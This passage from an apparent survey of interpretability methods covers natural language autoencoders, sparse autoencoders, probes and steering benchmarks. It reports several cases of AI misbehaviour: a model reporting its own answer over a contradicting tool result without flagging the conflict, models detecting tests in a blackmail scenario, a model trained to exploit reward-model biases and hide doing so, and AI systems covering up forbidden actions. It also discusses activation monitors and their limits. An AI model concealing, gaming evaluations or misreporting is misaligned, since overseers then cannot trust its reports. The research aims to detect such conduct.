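The verbalizer initially outputs nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to name the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude received only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be computing.

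The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, but penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from its warm-started version. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

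Chalnev independently developed a similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) and judged that the outputs were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they knew what information a good description should contain. Scores rose during reinforcement learning for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything hidden.

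More persuasive evidence comes from a bug that the descriptions helped explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply, and in one case before the prompt's only obvious Russian cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected from this that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

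The descriptions can also be turned into steering vectors. A researcher edits a description, passes both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference to the model's activation:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original),

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally chose "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

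The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed statements that even numbers are rewarded to say that they are penalised. The resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

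However, this result has a simpler possible explanation. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, so a vector that only weakened the information about the reward could have had the same effect. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the original descriptions. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes much of what the two descriptions share, including any false claims, so an edit can work even if most of the description is wrong.

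### The misreported tool result

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. In one test, the user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although the system prompt told it to report results accurately.

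This could have been deliberate deception, since the system prompt also said that the user couldn't see the tool's output. The NLA's descriptions suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer rather than the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

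They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it answered, the model attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

The graph supports the account of where 491 came from. It's weaker evidence about the model's intentions, because a model could work out the right answer first and still decide to hide the conflict. The main evidence against a plan to deceive is that the earlier descriptions don't mention deception, but an NLA can leave things out.

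### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. A transcript counted if the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed such awareness.

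Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rate responded to changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell in all eleven evaluations. These results support comparing rates between conditions, but they don't establish that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it openly.

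### How often the descriptions are wrong

Claims about the input text are easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. Haiku judged 64% of claims about themes to be true, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. False claims were usually related to the text's topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

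Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found even higher error rates in the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description correctly focused on a real name but gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Still, the descriptions were informative enough that a language model that read only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

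These rates may overstate the problem because descriptions often predict what comes next, and a judge shown only the preceding text may count those predictions as unsupported.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Because the index and FVE both rose during training, the correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more confabulation.

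Lek and colleagues also changed the reward. Under the usual loss, the reconstructor's best guess points towards the average of all activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and a description narrows this to left or right. The average is still zero, so the description gets no reward for ruling out up and down. Their Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise, so ruling out two directions now increases the reward. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

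| Model | Anthropic's release | Retrained with the usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | None | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Most claims still failed the check, and the new reward doesn't test whether a claim is true either.

### Why false text can give a good reconstruction

Suppose someone trains an NLA on the three-number model, with c fixed at zero. There are only two middle states, and two different NLAs can rebuild both perfectly:

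| Middle state | First NLA's description | Second NLA's description | Reconstruction by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | "A true statement" | "A false statement" | (1, 1, 0) |
| (−1, −1, 0) | "A false statement" | "A true statement" | (−1, −1, 0) |

The second NLA's descriptions are always wrong, but its reconstructor has learned the reversed meanings, so both NLAs have a loss of zero and an FVE of 1. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves in general that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent swap of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues the same point philosophically: a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

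The warm start gives words their ordinary meanings, and the penalty discourages drift from those meanings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so their NLAs weren't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But this protection depends on an accurate warm start.

A July 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B compared an NLA trained in the usual way with one trained from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, meaning true of the text, and 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% and raised the second's only slightly, from 0.08%.

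The false descriptions may have worked so well because they were partly true. Claude almost always quoted the text's last few words correctly, even when told to invent everything. A third NLA, trained only on the paragraph about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The invented details may also have varied with the topic in ways the reconstructor could learn.

Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor and so remain in the descriptions.

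The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training run for that model. Even its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61). The results therefore don't show how often a well-trained NLA for a large model is wrong, but they do show that a high FVE isn't enough to establish that an NLA's descriptions are true.

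Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader reject a false account. A language model had to pick out a true summary of one aspect of a conversation, shown alongside eight false ones with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% means the description helped no more than one from another conversation and 100% is perfect, NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The conversation itself scored 92 to 100%. Some of this gap may arise because a short description of one activation can't cover every detail of a conversation.

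### Does the text say more than the prompt?

Even a true description may be of little use if it only repeats what a researcher could read in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information available only from a model's internals. The paper tests two earlier methods for reading activations, one of which uses the LatentQA training data that activation oracles later adopted.

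The LatentQA-trained reader of Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 64% of questions such as which currency a country uses. The same language model did equally well when given the prompt instead of the activations. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate on most topics. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

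They then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The prompts didn't contain these facts, so a reader model could get them only from the activations. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the reader was trained on the facts, so the activations of the model under study didn't contain them. The LatentQA-trained reader still gave the invented answers 12 to 45% of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from the activations.

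These tests used 8-billion-parameter models and older methods. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on activation oracles, with real foods and sports assigned at random to fictional people. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without the training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So activation oracles can recover some facts that aren't in the prompt, but they miss most of them.

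The objection also applies to NLAs, because a verbalizer is a capable language model and could recognise a famous benchmark from hints in an activation even if the model under study had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but suspect that seeing only one activation limits such inferences. In the audits where NLAs helped uncover a model's hidden motive, the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so it had the same knowledge.

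Denamganaï examined whether methods that read activations can reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. This can't be determined from the prompt alone, so Denamganaï reran the model without the hint to find the correct answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a language model reading them could recover little about its effect. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on this question, while the NLA had to mention the hint without being asked about it. An activation oracle did no better, though Denamganaï gave it only a general request to describe the text and used activations from a layer it wasn't trained on.

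### Reading for repeated themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and not trusting individual details. They give a specific claim more weight if it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens, and they check claims about the input against the original text. They check claims about the model's reasoning with another method, as they did with the attribution graph.

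They have some evidence for the advice about repetition. When they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of various texts, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the input, so repetition may be a less reliable guide to claims about the model's reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues found a stronger effect when they asked activation oracles the same question repeatedly. The models under study had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. A single answer from the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised precision to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases. Checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time, such as reporting a fact that it learned in training but the model under study didn't.

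## Which method does best when they are tested on the same task?

The best method depends on whether the researcher wants to detect a concept, change it, or find one that nobody has thought of. Most of the evidence so far concerns one method at a time, but a few studies have tested several methods on the same task, often alongside a simpler alternative such as writing a better prompt.

### Detecting a known concept

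A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can train an ordinary probe on the activations. An SAE breaks each activation into latents that may represent concepts, so a probe trained on the latents might need fewer examples or make fewer mistakes. The latents can't contain more information than the activation, because the SAE computes them from it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They ran each prompt through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They trained five standard classifiers, including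 logistic regression and a small neural network, directly on the activations.

The comparison simulates two researchers who, for each task, pick the method that does best on validation data. Only one has SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, that researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average AUROC on new data than the researcher without SAEs.

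SAEs had little room to improve results when data were plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the conditions harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any setting. In eight further tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

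Irrelevant latents explain part of this. For three of the eight tasks, one language model labelled the top eight latents and another ranked the labels by relevance. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked label was "mentions of living rooms" and the lowest was about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the altered prompts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task. The researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight latents. SAE probes also worked better when the SAE had more active latents, so the sparsity that is supposed to make latents readable probably discards information that a classifier can use.

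*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly found that plain linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, is also an author of the 113-task study, so the two results aren't fully independent. Beating SAEs doesn't make a probe a good monitor, since the probe that missed 87% of the harmful requests in HarmBench was also a plain one.

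Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, started from concept descriptions instead of existing datasets. They took the descriptions from the automated labels of SAE latents, 500 for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model generated 72 ordinary responses. The test set also contained harder examples that used a related word in another sense. For the concept of river banks, this could be a sentence about a savings bank.

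Methods trained on these examples did best at detection, including the simple difference of averages. SAEs were not competitive. Part of the gap could come from the training data. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a trained detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o mini's style, while an SAE latent chosen by its label gains nothing from that difference. The harder examples limit this advantage because GPT-4o mini wrote those too.

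AxBench handicaps SAEs more seriously by treating each latent's label as correct. If a latent labelled "river banks" actually responds to water, it will fail the test even if it detects water perfectly. AxBench therefore measures latents and their labels together. This is fair to someone who has to choose latents by reading labels, but it is a weaker measure of what the SAE has found.

### Changing what a model writes

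The other half of AxBench tests steering. The model answers an ordinary instruction while a researcher pushes it towards a concept. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expresses the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while one that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

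Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only method working on activations that came close. It learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, and trains that direction jointly to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. SAEs again did worse than the difference of averages.

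Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the original comparison had underrated SAEs. They selected and relabelled latents with a pipeline that uses labelled data, and the SAE then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. This suggests that many of the failures came from choosing the wrong latent or mislabelling it. But the pipeline gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not matter much for steering, which fits the result on probes.

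In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) included the lenses in a similar comparison. They gave 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tried to make the model mention one of ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, within 30 tokens.

A lens only reads activations, so they had to work out how to write with one. They computed the lens's scores z for an activation, replaced the score of the target word i with

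z′ᵢ = α · max(z),

and used an approximate inverse of the lens to turn the altered scores back into an activation. With α above 1, the target becomes the strongest word in the reading.

Prompting outperformed every other method. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60% while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed larger changes to the activations and damaged the text more. ReFT-r1, available only for Gemma 2 2B, was the only other activation-based method that performed about as well as the lenses.

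The probes steered badly even though they had all scored 100% on held-out sentences. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes learned accidental patterns in the 200 pairs of training sentences. They blame the SAEs' results mainly on the latents' labels. For example, a latent labelled as references to coffee was sometimes about beans, and strengthening it only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

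The test also suits the lenses unusually well, because success meant producing a particular word and a lens already has a direction for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens could not be used to make the model write in French, because no token stands for French as a language. Prompting generally did best on broader goals like this one too, and no other method was consistent across models. One intervention for religion produced nonsensical text, asking whether the reader knew that the piano is "a Christian Muslim".

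In the three-number model, the logit lens would come last at steering. It reads the second coordinate, so steering along that coordinate turns the false statement (−1, −1, c) into (−1, 1, c), and the later layers overwrite the change. Adding the difference of averages, (2, 2, 0), gives (1, 1, c) and changes the answer to "True". A lens direction is useful for steering only if the later layers carry the change through to the output.

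Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods pushed the model's activations. The SAE directions were somewhat similar to those of probes and steering vectors, but almost at right angles to those of the lenses, even for topics where all the methods succeeded. Several quite different directions can therefore make a model talk about yoga, so success with one of them is poor evidence that it is the direction the model uses to represent yoga.

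### Neurons as ready-made tools

SAEs, probes and steering vectors all require training, whereas a model's own neurons can be used as they are. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, although trained classifiers were usually better at detecting harmful text. A neuron is therefore a reasonable first choice when there are no labels, and a trained SAE should at least outperform it.

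Neurons have another practical advantage for studying how fine-tuning changes a model. The fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original, so researchers can compare the two versions one neuron at a time, whereas two SAEs trained separately may have quite different latents. Shone and Dunlap used this to find hidden behaviours in models that had been deliberately altered by training. Some had backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger), and some had become broadly harmful after training on one kind of bad behaviour. Others had picked up a trait from another model's outputs, even though those outputs never mentioned the trait.

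They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those whose effect carried over to new questions seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge would not reveal this, just as one classifier's failure doesn't prove complete removal.

### Isolating one internal variable

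Steering benchmarks reward any change that produces the desired text. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a stricter test. Each method must find the part of the activation that holds a given variable, which the model might compute on the way to an answer. The evaluators then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as it should if the variable had also taken its value from that input.

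Distributed alignment search, which uses training examples to learn which part of the activation to swap, did best. SAE latents did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. Again, the method trained to find the target had an advantage over SAEs, which are trained without it.

A high score on this test still leaves some doubt about the mechanism, because distributed alignment search was especially prone to exploiting the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted. The test also doesn't require a method to find the smallest correct part. In the three-number model, swapping only a and swapping both a and b change the answer equally well, so a method would get full marks for either.

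*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs with one another, scoring them on practical tasks as well as on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity. It finds that SAEs with better results on the usual measures don't reliably do better on the tasks. For example, a developer who ranked SAEs by explained variance alone would have rejected the Matryoshka design.

### Finding something nobody has named

The tasks so far all start with a known concept, so a researcher can collect examples of it. A method that learns from those examples will tend to beat one that doesn't. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

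In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda describes the same experience. His team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. The SAEs did worse than linear probes and steering vectors whenever the researchers knew which concept they wanted, but were "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations. Google DeepMind gives an example in which researchers wanted to know how the answers of xAI's Grok 4 differed from those of its competitors. They fed the answers to an open model, examined which SAE latents became active, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious. An SAE can be useful for this even if many of its labels are wrong, because its suggestions only have to be worth checking.

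Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a contest that is a harder test of this argument. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The model's makers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

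An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to work out what was wrong with the model. It could always talk to the model, and in different versions of the contest it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The agent won only if its report showed that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough.

Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help in any version. It had latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

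The comparison favored the NLA, however. Researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. Its weights therefore already contained the concept that the SAE would have had to learn. In an earlier study of the same model, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents but failed with one trained without them.

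The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer.

The grading may also have helped the NLA a little. The earlier rubric gave too little credit to correct reports, so the researchers added a clause giving evidence from inside the model the same weight as evidence from the training data. They also graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the automated grader, and froze the rubric before the final scoring.

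A plain text search was sometimes just as good. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA added nothing in that case. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages of training and looked mostly there. The NLA improved their results. But it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits agents found in any version of the test, so it helped by explaining the habits.

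This was a search for something unknown, and the SAE failed at it. The argument for using SAEs in discovery therefore holds only if the concept is common enough in the SAE's training data to get a latent. Caution in Grok 4's answers easily meets this condition, because caution is an ordinary concept and the pattern recurs across many answers. A motive that a model learned from a few unusual documents may not meet it, and a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for can't check. Findings from Kantamneni and colleagues also weaken the argument, because simple methods without an SAE gave similar results to SAEs in exposing mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets. The claim about known concepts has much stronger support than the claim about unknown ones.

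| Task | Study | Winner | Margin | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a labelled property | Kantamneni and colleagues | Plain probes | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss overall | Only covers concepts with labelled examples |
| Detect a described concept | Wu and colleagues | Difference of averages and other trained directions | SAEs not competitive | Assumes that the SAE's labels are right |
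| Steer towards a described concept | Wu and colleagues | Prompting, then fine-tuning | SAEs behind the difference of averages | SAEs come close to LoRA with better selection and labels |
| Make a model mention a topic | Bhalla and colleagues | Prompting, then the lenses | Lenses succeed 50 to 60% of the time with coherent text | Success means producing a word, which suits lenses |
| Isolate an internal variable | *MIB* | Distributed alignment search | SAE latents no better than single numbers in the activation | The winner can exploit hidden pathways |
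| Find a hidden motive | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Agents with an NLA | Success without training data, and no reliable gain from SAEs | The NLA began as a copy of the audited model |

### What two laboratories concluded

In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures its progress on tasks it can test today.

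Nanda illustrates the change with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had seemed perfectly behaved in tests for misalignment, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model stopped treating the evaluation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again. Prompting did best in both steering comparisons above, but it would probably have been a poor substitute here, because telling a model that it isn't being tested gives it little reason to stop treating the evaluation as a test.

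Google DeepMind wrote in a companion post that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". The team would therefore rather gather evidence about a particular incident than try to prove that a model is safe. For example, it might investigate whether a model that put a security flaw into important code was scheming or confused. It assigns probes, which take little compute, to screen everything a model does, and uses SAEs and models that read activations to generate hypotheses for other methods to check.

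Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a full account of how models work, and now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

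According to Lindsey, it has proved difficult to describe a model's mechanisms completely, and translating activations into text has been more practical. Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for monitors it runs on its models in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the many false details in NLA descriptions.

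The compute that NLAs need also limits their use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a single conversation, so a monitor built this way has to be run on selected tokens. Linear probes, which both companies already use to screen for known kinds of misuse, need little enough compute to run on every token.
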